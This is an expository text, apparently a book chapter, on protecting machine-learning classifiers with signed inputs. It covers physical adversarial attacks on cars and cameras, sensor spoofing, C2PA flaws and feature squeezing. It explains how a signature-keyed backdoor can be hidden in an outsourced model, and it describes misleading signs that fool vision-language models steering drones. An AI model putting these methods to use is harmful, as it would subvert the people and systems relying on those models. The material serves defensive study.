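In a made-up example, the inputs are black-and-white digits of 28 by 28 pixels, so x has 784 bits. The classifier errs on 2% of them, or on 95% if an attacker may flip 30 pixels. The signature has 512 bits and the encoded key has 20,000, with a code that corrects errors in up to 5% of the key's bits. An efficient attacker can change 1,000 bits and still succeed only about 2% of the time. An unlimited attacker finds the 30 pixels, searches for a signature that fits the result, and succeeds at least 95% of the time with at most 542 changes.

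In this example, the efficient attacker's budget is large enough to replace the entire picture. The attacker still cannot sign any new picture, so the protection holds whether or not x′ resembles x.

Fresh keys are a problem in a real system because they let anyone generate valid examples. An attacker can take any adversarial example, sign it with a new key, encode that key and submit the result, and the classifier will accept it. This is not an attack under the theorem's definition, because the attacker has not made a small change to a given input, but it is still an adversarial example in the broad sense, and an admission rule has to stop those too. A practical system would therefore use the first construction and store a trusted source's public key in the device that checks inputs. It would then need neither the code nor a limit on how much the attacker may change.

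### When the model must answer

Refusing to classify an input is not always acceptable. Garg and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign classifier, which has to output something even when an image looks suspicious. They built a second task for this setting, with two equally common labels. Inputs labelled 1 contain n copies of a valid signature on x, and inputs labelled 0 contain n copies of a random string that is not a valid signature. They encode both x and the public key with an error-correcting code. The classifier answers 1 if any of the n copies is valid, and 0 otherwise.

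To turn a 1 into a 0, the attacker would have to spoil every copy, which takes at least n changes and exceeds the budget of ρn. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs only one valid signature but would have to forge it. An efficient attacker therefore almost never succeeds. An attacker with unlimited computation can find a valid signature by exhaustive search and write it over one copy. This works on every input labelled 0, so the classifier is wrong half the time.

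This second result is weaker support for a real defence than the first. The first construction works with any existing classifier, but in the second the label depends only on whether the signature is valid, so the classifier for this task could not read a traffic sign.

### Why the gap needs hard problems

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose that some classifier is appreciably safer against efficient attackers than against unlimited ones, with success rates α and β. Suppose too that someone can efficiently generate examples and check whether two inputs are within the budget. Then there is a way to generate problems in NP that have solutions nobody can efficiently find. (NP is the class of problems whose solutions, once found, are easy to check.)

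The proof expresses the search for an adversarial example as a logical formula. For a randomly drawn input x with label y, the formula is true exactly when x′ is within the budget of x and the classifier gives x′ a wrong label, so any solution is an adversarial example. At least a fraction β of these formulas have solutions, but an efficient algorithm can solve at most a fraction α of them. To widen the gap, Garg and colleagues combine many formulas into one, which is satisfied by solving a share of them midway between α and β. The combined formula almost always has a solution, and repeating the combination makes an efficient algorithm's chance of finding one negligible.

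Proving such a gap without assuming that some problem is hard would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved efficiently. Garg and colleagues leave open whether the gap would also imply that one-way functions exist, which signatures need.

### What the theorem supports

The theorem gives little reason to expect computational hardness to protect natural tasks such as image classification, though Garg and colleagues present it as evidence that this might one day happen. The hardness comes from signatures they added to the inputs, and ordinary photographs contain nothing similar. The attacks on image classifiers since 2013 also suggest that adversarial examples for ordinary networks are usually easy to find once the attacker has a usable gradient. Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody, who co-wrote the paper, had already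 shown that when the components of an input are statistically independent, an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples by changing only a small share of them. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that image classification remains an open question.

The theorem gives much stronger support for checking signatures before inputs reach the model, because a system's designer can often add signatures to the inputs deliberately. The result holds for any model, however fragile. But the check doesn't correct any of the model's errors, so an attacker who gets past it faces the same undefended classifier as before. A certificate or robust training can still help in that case, so a signature check doesn't replace them.

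The proof also assumes that the signer draws an honest input at random and signs it before the attacker sees it. A real source signs whatever reaches it, so an attacker who can influence what reaches it can obtain a genuine signature. Unforgeability does not prevent this, nor does it protect against a stolen key.

This defence assumes that attackers can't forge signatures, but they sometimes find a way to forge them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic found the attack with its Claude Mythos Preview model. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the attack cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and the designers withdrew the scheme from the US standards process the next day. No production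 system was affected.

Later in the year Anthropic published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, a signature standard that the US has already adopted. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that 21 independent cryptographers reviewed the attack and found that, at the sizes the standard uses, it takes far more computing power than older attacks, which are themselves impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the attack does not break this kind of cryptography.

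Security also depends on how a device uses its key. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes an attack on unpadded RSA, a widely used public-key scheme. The attack cuts the work of breaking a 2,048-bit key from 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰, but it needs a device that will apply its private key to any number an attacker sends, billions of times. A signing device should therefore hash and format each message itself instead of applying its key to raw numbers.

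These cases are a reason for caution, but signatures still have a far better record than the defences that Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues broke. If a scheme fails, the operator can replace it without retraining the model, although specialised equipment may be hard to update.

### A camera on a factory line

A closed production line is close to the best case for this defence. Suppose one camera photographs each part on a conveyor belt, one computer runs a model to detect defects, and an attacker who has broken into the factory's network wants a defective part to pass. Every legitimate input comes from that camera, so the computer can refuse all other inputs with little disruption.

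Without signatures, an attacker on the network can replace a camera's images quite easily. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, attacked a test car's camera that used GigE Vision, a standard for sending images over Ethernet that is also common in factories. Their tool could pause the camera, send pictures of a stop sign in its place, and then restart it. It could also replace part of a frame without pausing the camera. Each frame travels as about 265 packets, and the tool sent forged packets with the right frame number just before the real ones arrived. A standard object detector recognised the false signs and red lights, even when the tool had replaced less than a tenth of the frame.

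If the factory camera has a private key, it can sign each frame's pixels together with a frame number and the time. The computer stores the camera's public key and accepts a frame only if the signature is valid, the frame number is higher than that of the last accepted frame, and the signed time is close to the time on the computer's clock.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Why the computer refuses the frame |
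|---|---|---|
| Altered file | Changes pixels on the way from camera to computer | The signature no longer fits |
| Injected frame | Pauses the camera and sends a picture of a sound part | The attacker cannot sign it |
| Injected patch | Replaces a few packets so that part of the frame is false | The signature covers the whole frame |
| Replay | Sends an old signed frame of a sound part again | The frame number is too low |
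| Delay | Holds back a new frame and delivers it later | The time is too old |

The computer needs a separate check for replayed frames, because their signatures are still valid. GigE Vision already numbers and timestamps its frames, but the standard does not require the receiver to check either. Peri and Wool note that one camera maker's default software ignores the frame numbers, while MATLAB's image toolbox reports an error if someone replays an old frame. Checking unsigned numbers would only slow an attacker down, since they can read the current values from the network and copy the pattern. Once the camera signs the numbers, the attacker cannot change them. The computer can allow gaps in the numbering, because networks lose packets, but it must never accept a number that goes backwards. The camera must also keep its count through a power cut, because if the count restarts from zero and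 the computer resets too, old recordings could pass the number check.

With just one camera and one computer, the factory could instead use a message authentication code, a similar check in which both devices hold the same secret key. But anyone who steals the key from the computer can forge frames, whereas a stolen verification key can't be used to sign them. Peri and Wool mention that AUTOSAR, a standard for vehicle software, already combines authentication with replay prevention on a car's internal networks.

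They designed their own defence for equipment that has no cryptography. The receiver sends the camera a command to change the width of each frame by a few pixels, chosen at random, and checks that the returned frame has the right width. An injected patch made for the wrong width comes out slanted and discoloured, so the detector no longer recognises it. In road tests, the best attack had a 0.2% chance of keeping a false stop sign in view for 0.2 seconds, but stopping a car takes about 2.5 seconds.

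The method suits a car because the attacker has to guess correctly for dozens of frames in a row. But a factory may photograph each part only once, so with eight possible widths an attacker would guess right one time in eight, which is far too often for an inspection line. The method also fails if the attacker can read the commands that set the width. A signature has neither weakness.

The signature check should run as close to the model as possible, on a machine that the attacker does not control. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) describes an attack that alters video in real time before it reaches the object-detection model. The attacker is assumed to have access either to the video stream or to the local computer that processes it. A signature check stops an attacker who has access only to the stream, but one with access to the computer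 can alter frames after they pass the check.

An attacker who cannot get a defective part accepted can still stop the line by corrupting one packet in every frame, which would make the computer reject every frame. For a factory, this is probably better than passing defective parts, because people notice a stopped line, but the factory still loses production. Signatures also don't protect against an attacker who changes what is in front of the lens.

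### Signatures that hide a backdoor

An attacker can use the same mathematics against the people who rely on a model. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company returns a model that performs well in every test but contains a hidden backdoor, which lets the company change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

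The construction almost reverses the one by Garg and colleagues. The company generates a key pair and builds the verification key into the model. The altered model treats part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. It gives the answer specified in the message if the signature is valid, and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. To trigger the backdoor, the company writes the answer it wants into one bit of the input, signs the message, and puts the signature in the part of the input that the model checks. With an n-bit signature, this changes at most n + 1 bits.

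An ordinary input almost never contains a valid signature by chance, so the bank's accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor. No efficient tester who can only query the model can distinguish the backdoored version from the original. Even someone who reads the model's code and sees the verification step cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature. Collecting examples of the backdoor in use does not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler version that uses a checksum instead of a signature, but an observer who saw enough examples could learn to trigger that one.

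In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built the signature version for image classifiers. They hide the message and signature in the lowest-order bits of chosen pixels, where the change is too small to see. A separate program extracts them and, if the signature is valid, swaps the correct label for a wrong one. Rounding off those bits before classification would destroy the trigger. But Goldwasser and colleagues note that an error-correcting code can make a signature-based trigger survive small disturbances, so a company that expected the rounding could prepare for it.

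Ngo and colleagues also use a signature check as a defence, so that only authorised users get correct predictions. The check doesn't restrict what those users submit, so they could still send an adversarial example.

Whether signed inputs would block a backdoor depends on who controls the part of the input that carries the trigger. On the factory line, an attacker on the network could not add the hidden signature that triggers the backdoor without invalidating the camera's own signature. For the bank, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest hiding the trigger in the last digits of the requested loan amount. The bank could require signed statements of the customer's income and savings, but customers choose the loan amount themselves, so they could still include the trigger.

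## When a genuine source delivers a hostile input

An attacker who cannot forge a camera's signature can still change what the camera records. A signature check stops inputs that the attacker creates, or alters after signing, but premise 2 also requires the admission rule to stop inputs that the attacker shapes before the camera signs them.

Suppose a roadside camera signs a photograph of a stop sign. Someone might take the signature as support for any of three claims:

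- Data: these pixels left this camera at 9:04 and nobody has changed them since.
- Scene: a real stop sign was standing at this junction.
- Author: the highway authority, which is entitled to put up stop signs, put up this one.

The signature supports only the claim about data. The camera would produce an equally valid signature if someone held a poster in front of it, and nothing in the photograph proves who put the sign up. How much this matters depends on whether an adversarial example still works as a physical object photographed by a camera.

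### Printed images

In the early attacks on image classifiers, researchers gave the altered file directly to the model. Accepting only images signed by a camera would have prevented this. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether the attacks also worked through a camera. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool a classifier called Inception v3, printed both versions on an office printer, and photographed the pages in ordinary indoor light with a hand-held phone roughly facing the page. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the classifier's accuracy was as follows.

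| Attack | Altered files | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

Printing and photographing the images made no difference to the crudest attack but removed most of the effect of the strongest one. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that many-step attacks depend on subtle patterns that the camera is more likely to destroy. They did not try to adapt any of the attacks to the camera. When they used only images whose altered files had fooled the model with high confidence, the one-step attack reduced accuracy on the photographs to 5.1%.

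*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) later adapted the attacks. It followed the same procedure, with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, but calculated the loss from the model's outputs on the printed and photographed images. Printing has no usable gradient, so the attack used the same shortcut that broke several of the defences with hidden gradients. The ordinary attacks failed after printing because the printer and camera acted as an unintended input-cleaning defence, but the adapted attacks reduced accuracy to zero in many cases.

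### Solid objects and road signs

A flat page seen from the front is an easy target. To fool a classifier from many angles, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, averaged over random views of an object. If x is the original pattern on its surface, x′ the altered pattern and t(x′) one random view of it, they maximised

E[log P(target | t(x′))] − λ·E[d(t(x′), t(x))].

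The first term is large when the model assigns the attacker's chosen label from most views. The second penalises visible change, measured by a distance d, and λ sets the balance between the two. The random views varied in viewing angle, viewing distance and lighting, and included camera noise and the colour errors of a 3D printer.

The team then printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make the classifier label it a rifle, and took 100 photographs of it from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, a turtle in 2, and something else in 16. It labelled a baseball designed to look like an espresso to the classifier as an espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. An attack that has to work under more conditions generally needs a larger change to the object.

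Road signs pose a further difficulty for the attacker, who can alter the sign but not its background. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) restricted their changes to chosen patches of a stop sign and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. They optimised the changes over real photographs taken at different distances and angles, as well as simulated variations. This produced black and white stickers that looked like ordinary vandalism.

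A classifier read a road sign with stickers on it as a 45 mph speed limit in every photograph taken from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. It made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video filmed while driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph. Stickers made for a second classifier succeeded in 80% of the still photographs and 87.5% of the sampled frames.

These figures overstate the danger to real cars. Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers, knew all the parameters, and cropped each image to the sign by hand. With less careful cropping, the stickers produced the intended label only 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other. A car also has to detect the sign in the scene before classifying it, and according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the stickers did not fool the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues later extended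 the method to attack one detector. They advised designers not to rely on the noise of the physical world as a defence.

### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Each attack aimed to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the car. The team could not see inside the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on public models and hoped the attacks would transfer. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, three times each. Only two combinations worked, both hiding a stop sign from the same car in all three trials. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer between research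 models.

Memory may be one reason. After the team showed a sign for one second, the system in three of the four cars kept it in memory for at least a minute and cleared it only when the car passed the spot. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If it has a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign throughout only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once. Even with a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, the attacker succeeds 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the time.

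In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce pictures that look like logos or street art but that a sign detector reads as a road sign. They drove two commercial cars from leading brands past the pictures, ten times for each arrangement, and in 97% of the runs the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning.

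The attacker could put such a picture on a billboard or the back of a van without touching an official sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the team's images for real signs. The disguise was only moderately good, since 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life. The car tests measured what the dashboard displayed. Only a simulation tested whether a car would brake, and the picture caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs.

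Some attacks are invisible to passers-by. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) displayed patterns in near-infrared light. They tested 12 models on two traffic signs at up to 20 metres and reported high success rates. The attacker can change the pattern or trigger it remotely.

Other attacks use words that anyone can read. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading signs in view of vision-language models that control drones and vehicles. The Decoder reports that a sign reading "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car fooled a drone searching for a police car, and that attacks on that tracking system succeeded 95.5% of the time. The team also tested the method on a real robotic vehicle.

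If the cameras in these experiments had signed every frame, every signature would have been valid. Signing would still have made the attacks harder by ruling out direct edits to the pixels. The model or the system around it has to provide the rest of the protection. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a small test of more robust models on photographs of a real speed-limit sign with two paper strips stuck to it. Four ordinary classifiers were right in 6 of 16 photographs, and defended versions were right in 12. The strips had been designed on other models, so an attacker who targeted the defended versions might do better.

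### Knocking the sign over

Gilmer and colleagues raised a simpler objection to the work on stop signs. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. None of these requires knowledge of machine learning, and knocking the sign down works regardless of the lighting or viewing angle.

This objection applies to robust models as much as to signed cameras. When the stop sign is down, the camera records the junction accurately, and a classifier that reports no stop sign is correct. The attacker has succeeded without an adversarial example, so shrinking the error set E doesn't help either. Even without an attacker, signs blow over in the wind and some people wear T-shirts with speed limits printed on them, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing and misleading signs, perhaps by slowing down at every junction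 where it cannot see what is coming. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that resistance to tiny changes would justify a classifier's lower accuracy on ordinary signs.

The objection is strongest against attacks that hide a sign. It is weaker when the attacker needs to go unnoticed or wants to choose the moment. A fallen sign affects human drivers too, and someone will probably report it. An infrared display can affect machines without affecting human drivers, and the attacker can trigger it for a particular car. The street-art pictures also make a car react to a sign that no human driver can see, which knocking a sign over cannot do. An attacker could put up an ordinary fake sign instead, but that is easier to recognise as a crime.

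### False readings from the sensor

An attacker can also interfere with the sensor instead of changing the scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes a sticker with a pattern of dots that goes on the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to alter each object that might come into view. Sound and radio waves can have a similar effect on other sensors without contact.

A microphone shows how this works. Ideally its output is proportional to the sound pressure s, but real microphones add a small distortion, so the output is closer to a·s + b·s². The attacker takes a spoken command m(t) and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone:

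s(t) = (1 + m(t))·cos(ωt).

People cannot hear this, because all its energy is at ultrasonic frequencies. But squaring it gives

s² = ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)² + terms at twice the ultrasonic frequency.

The microphone's output now contains the command m(t) as an ordinary signal at audible frequencies. The device filters out the remaining ultrasound and passes the command to its speech recogniser. In 2017 an attack called DolphinAttack used this effect to give silent commands to Siri, Alexa and the voice-controlled navigation system of an Audi.

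Other sensors fail in similar ways. Phones measure movement with a tiny mechanical part that vibrates strongly at certain frequencies, and researchers controlled a phone's motion readings by playing a YouTube video through its own speaker. Radio interference has caused pacemakers to withhold pacing shocks and made a thermometer circuit read −1,409°F, far below absolute zero.

If such a device signs its readings, it also signs the false ones, because the interference happens before the reading becomes digital. A range check would catch −1,409°F, but an attacker with finer control would choose a believable temperature. Comparing two sensors that work on different physical principles is a better check, because the attacker has to produce matching errors in both. Manufacturers can also shield the sensor. After researchers reported an acoustic attack on movement sensors, one manufacturer advised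 customers to mount the circuit board so that it would not vibrate at the sensor's sensitive frequency.

### Photographs with content credentials

News photography is the largest practical trial so far of cameras that sign their photographs. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose participants include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a standard for "content credentials". Vilesov, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Solutions to Deepfakes*, explain how a camera uses it. A certificate authority confirms the manufacturer's identity and certifies its public key. The camera then signs each photograph and attaches the signature to the file. A viewer's software checks that the signature is valid and that the key belongs to a trusted manufacturer.

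The signed record, called a manifest, can also include statements about when, where and how someone made or edited the image. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that these credentials describe a file's history. C2PA was not designed to establish whether the picture truthfully represents an event, though they say some of its promoters have suggested otherwise.

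The easiest way to exploit a genuine source is to photograph a fake. Vilesov and colleagues generated a synthetic image and photographed it with a camera app that implements C2PA. The photo passed verification, correctly, because the app had recorded those pixels. An attacker who wants to fool a model instead of a person can do the same with an adversarial image, and the printing experiments show that such images can still fool a model after being photographed.

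Golaszewski and colleagues also found that the standard often fails to protect even the data. They examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and several products that implement it, and found these problems:

- Nothing in the signed data refers to the trusted timestamp, so an attacker can replace the timestamp without breaking the signature.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stores GPS coordinates in a part of the file that the signature does not cover. The team changed the location, and a checking tool displayed the false one without a warning.
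- Certificates expire. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file had not changed.
- Checking whether a manufacturer has revoked a certificate is optional, partly for privacy reasons.

Nikon faced the last problem when Adam Horshack showed how to get a Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in 2025. Revocation is the right response to a compromised device, but it works only if the software that verifies signatures also checks for revocation. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested the image months later, Adobe's tool still reported a valid signature. Another approved tool reported an invalid one, and neither reported the revocation.

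The team considers the underlying cryptography sound and attributes the problems to the way the specification uses it. None of them involved breaking a signature scheme. Version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns. The team advises against relying on C2PA for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures until those concerns are addressed.

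An admission rule based on C2PA would have to be stricter than the standard. It would need to check for revoked certificates every time and ignore any field the signature does not cover. Expired certificates are a problem for premise 4 instead, since a strict rule would refuse old but genuine photographs.

### Signing closer to the sensor

One response is to sign the image as close as possible to the point where light becomes data. Jang (2025), in *Signing Right Away*, points out that in most phones and cameras the image sensor sends raw pixels to the processor without encryption or authentication. An attacker can buy an adapter that converts a computer's video output into the format the sensor uses, connect it in place of the sensor, and play a fake video into the device. Software on the device then signs the fake as the device's own recording.

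In Jang's design, the sensor and processor first prove their identities to each other. The sensor encrypts each frame and adds an authentication code and a counter, so an attacker cannot alter frames or replay old ones. The processor then prepares and signs the image in a part of the chip that the main operating system cannot reach. The private key never leaves that area. This matters because, as Jang notes, the security firm ElcomSoft had extracted signing keys from the firmware of earlier Canon and Nikon cameras.

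Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, proposes signing the image on a dedicated chip immediately after the sensor's output becomes digital or, more practically, inside the image processor. Signing earlier leaves less room for tampering but makes ordinary use harder. Cameras adjust nearly every picture after that point, and people then crop it or correct the lighting. Any such change breaks the match with the signature, so a viewer has to compare the edited picture with the signed original.

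Giving each camera its own key also threatens privacy, because anyone can link all the pictures it took, which could expose a journalist working under a hostile government. Cameras could share a key, but then stealing it from one would discredit all of them. Kherraz prefers to give each chip a set of keys and have it choose one at random for each picture.

Both designs secure the path from the sensor to the file, but neither prevents someone from photographing a screen. To detect this, Vilesov and colleagues suggest recording depth as well as colour. A camera can distinguish a flat screen from a real scene by moving slightly, by using two lenses in different positions, or by measuring distances with a laser. An attacker might defeat a two-lens camera by showing each lens a different image, as a virtual-reality headset does for a person's eyes. Properties such as polarisation, the direction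 in which light waves vibrate, are harder to imitate, but measuring them requires more expensive sensors.

Depth checks also have trouble with genuine photographs of flat objects, such as paintings and documents. Vilesov and colleagues would therefore label pictures as flat or three-dimensional and let the viewer decide. An automated system would need a rule for each use. A bank could not reasonably reject photographs of documents for being flat, but a factory could reject a flat image where its camera should be viewing a solid part.

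Even a perfect depth sensor would accept the turtle and the stop sign with stickers on it, because both are real solid objects. In these attacks the camera records the scene accurately, but the model misclassifies the object.

### Attackers with valid credentials

So far the attacker has been an outsider who manipulates what a trusted device records. But some attackers are trusted sources with their own keys or accounts.

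The simplest case is an attacker who is a registered user. Gilmer and colleagues' examples include people who stream pay-per-view matches illegally and people who post objectionable content on social media. Both can open accounts like anyone else. If the site required every user to sign their uploads, the signatures on the pirated streams would still be valid.

A legitimate signer can also mislead by omission. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 images with AI and signed them with C2PA manifests that described them only as edited in a photo program. The manifests omitted the field that identifies AI-generated images, which is optional under the standard. The signatures were cryptographically valid, although the team used its own test certificate rather than one from a trusted authority.

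Each image also carried an invisible watermark that marked it as synthetic. The proposed check compares this watermark with the manifest, and it classified all 3,500 test images correctly. But it works only if the watermark is present. An attacker could use a generator that does not add one, or try to remove it. Without the watermark, the check could not distinguish the image from an ordinary signed photograph.

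Signatures do make it easier to hold such attackers responsible. A site can trace hostile uploads to an account and close that account, and a bank can report a customer who submits a doctored document. This deters attackers who need many attempts and cannot easily get a new identity. It is much less useful when accounts are free or when a single success is enough.

An insider already has access that an outsider would have to steal. On the factory line, an employee who loads the conveyor belt could put a sticker on a defective part, and the camera would sign an accurate picture of it. Requiring two sources to agree, such as a camera and a scale run by different people, can help because the insider then has to get the part past both. This helps only if the defect affects both measurements.

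An honest sender may also pass on a hostile input unknowingly. If an accountant signs an email and attaches a supplier's invoice, the signature shows that the accountant sent the invoice, but the supplier wrote it and may have hidden text in it that the accountant never saw. To rule this out, the recipient would need a signature from whoever wrote the content and a reason to trust them.

### Signing the author instead

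A signature from the author supports the third claim in the stop-sign example, that the highway authority put up the sign. The authority could create a short record for each sign, with its meaning, its coordinates, the direction of traffic it applies to and an expiry date. It could then sign the record and print it on the sign as a machine-readable code. A car would check the code with the authority's public key instead of relying only on a classifier.

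Stickers could make the code unreadable but could not turn "stop" into a valid speed limit. The car would reject the street-art pictures because they have no signed record. Someone could copy a genuine code and put it up at another junction, but its coordinates would not match the new location. To detect the mismatch, the car would need a reliable measurement of its own position, which gives the attacker another sensor to interfere with. The car would also have to read the code's fine detail from a distance, while a human driver needs only the sign's shape and a few large letters.

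A printed code still disappears when someone knocks the sign over. The authority could address this by publishing a digitally signed map of all its signs for cars to download in advance. A car would then expect a stop sign at the junction even if its camera did not detect one. An up-to-date map would address Gilmer and colleagues' objection better than any improvement to the classifier, but it would not show roadworks, accidents or police officers directing traffic.

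The main drawback of requiring signatures is that, until an authority had replaced or mapped all its signs, a car that ignored unsigned ones would drive through real stop signs. A car that obeyed both kinds would still be open to attacks on unsigned signs. One compromise is for the car to slow down for any sign but require a valid signature before it speeds up. This would prevent an attacker from using a false sign to raise the speed limit, but false stop signs would still work.

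Kherraz describes the same difficulty with photographs. Government agencies can sign propaganda. A scheme that relies on the signer's identity also cannot authenticate a picture taken by someone who never registered, and it is little use to people who distrust the institution that signed.

Author signatures work best where an application needs documents from a few known institutions that write the content themselves. Bank statements fit this description fairly well. Road signs fit it only partly, because a car still has to respond to a handwritten board warning that the bridge ahead has collapsed.

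## Making the input space small

When an attacker can influence what a genuine source sends, the defender has to rely on premise 3, that the model is right on the inputs that remain. The most direct way to ensure this is to admit so few distinct inputs that someone can test them all.

Suppose a bank's loan model takes only six numbers as input, such as income and savings, and each can have 1,000 values. There are then 1,000⁶ = 10¹⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 32,000 years. If the bank sorts each number into one of 20 bands, only 20⁶ = 64 million inputs remain, and testing them all takes about a minute. Banding loses precision, since the model can't distinguish between applicants at opposite ends of the same band.

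The tester also has to know the right answers. If the bank had a rule that gave the right answer for all 64 million forms, it could use the rule and would not need the model. It can still check weaker requirements, for instance that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal when nothing else changes, but this finds only some of the errors. The test also does nothing about applicants who lie, because the model then gives the right answer to a false form. (With only a few inputs, as in some control systems, a proof can cover the whole range of values without listing them.)

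### Counting images

Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacker can leave each value alone or move it up or down by as many as eight brightness steps, which gives 17 options. The number of variants is

17³⁰⁷² = 10^(3,072 × 1.2304) ≈ 10³⁷⁸⁰.

Pixel values near 0 or 255 have fewer options, so the true figure is a little lower. The tester knows the correct label for every variant, since it should match the original's, but cannot run the model on that many images.

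Rounding reduces the number. With three bits per colour value, each value has 2³ = 8 levels instead of 256, with seven boundaries between them. A change of up to eight steps now matters only if it takes a value across a boundary. If the values are evenly spread, the share within eight steps of a boundary is

7 × 16/255 ≈ 44%.

The attacker can therefore move about 1,349 of the 3,072 values to a neighbouring level and cannot affect the rest. With two options for each of the 1,349, the number of variants is

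2¹³⁴⁹ ≈ 10⁴⁰⁶.

Rounding reduces the number of variants by a factor of more than 10³³⁰⁰, but too many remain to test. Even rounding to one bit per value, which turns each colour fully on or off, leaves about 193 values near the single rounding boundary, and therefore 2¹⁹³ ≈ 10⁵⁸ variants.

These counts rule out exhaustive testing, but they do not show that an attack exists. A model might classify all 10⁴⁰⁶ images correctly, so the next step is to attack a model that uses rounding.

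### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argued that input spaces are often larger than a classifier needs, and that the excess gives attackers more opportunities to construct adversarial examples. They squeezed images in two main ways: colour-depth reduction, which is the rounding just described, and median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, often 2 by 2. Rounding removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few, such as a stray white dot in a dark area. For colour images, they added a filter that averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

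They first tried each squeezer alone. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels, rounding each pixel to black or white raised accuracy on adversarial examples from 13% to 62.7% and lowered accuracy on ordinary digits only from 99.43% to 99.33%. On CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, rounding to four bits raised accuracy on adversarial examples from 2.3% to 44.8% and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 94.8% to 93.1%.

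Xu and colleagues did not consider this good enough as a defence, so they built a detector. It runs the model on the original image x and on each squeezed version s(x), then compares the lists of class probabilities, g:

score(x) = max over s of ‖g(x) − g(s(x))‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. If the model gives 90% cat and 10% dog for the original but 20% cat and 80% dog for a squeezed version, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a possible 2. The detector refuses any image whose score exceeds a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set so that no more than 5% of the ordinary images used for calibration would exceed it.

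| Images | Successful adversarial examples detected | Ordinary images refused |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The adversarial examples came from eleven attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. The detector still caught only 21% of the successful fast gradient sign attacks on CIFAR-10 and 43% of those on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues suspected that these crude attacks made changes too large for the squeezers to remove.

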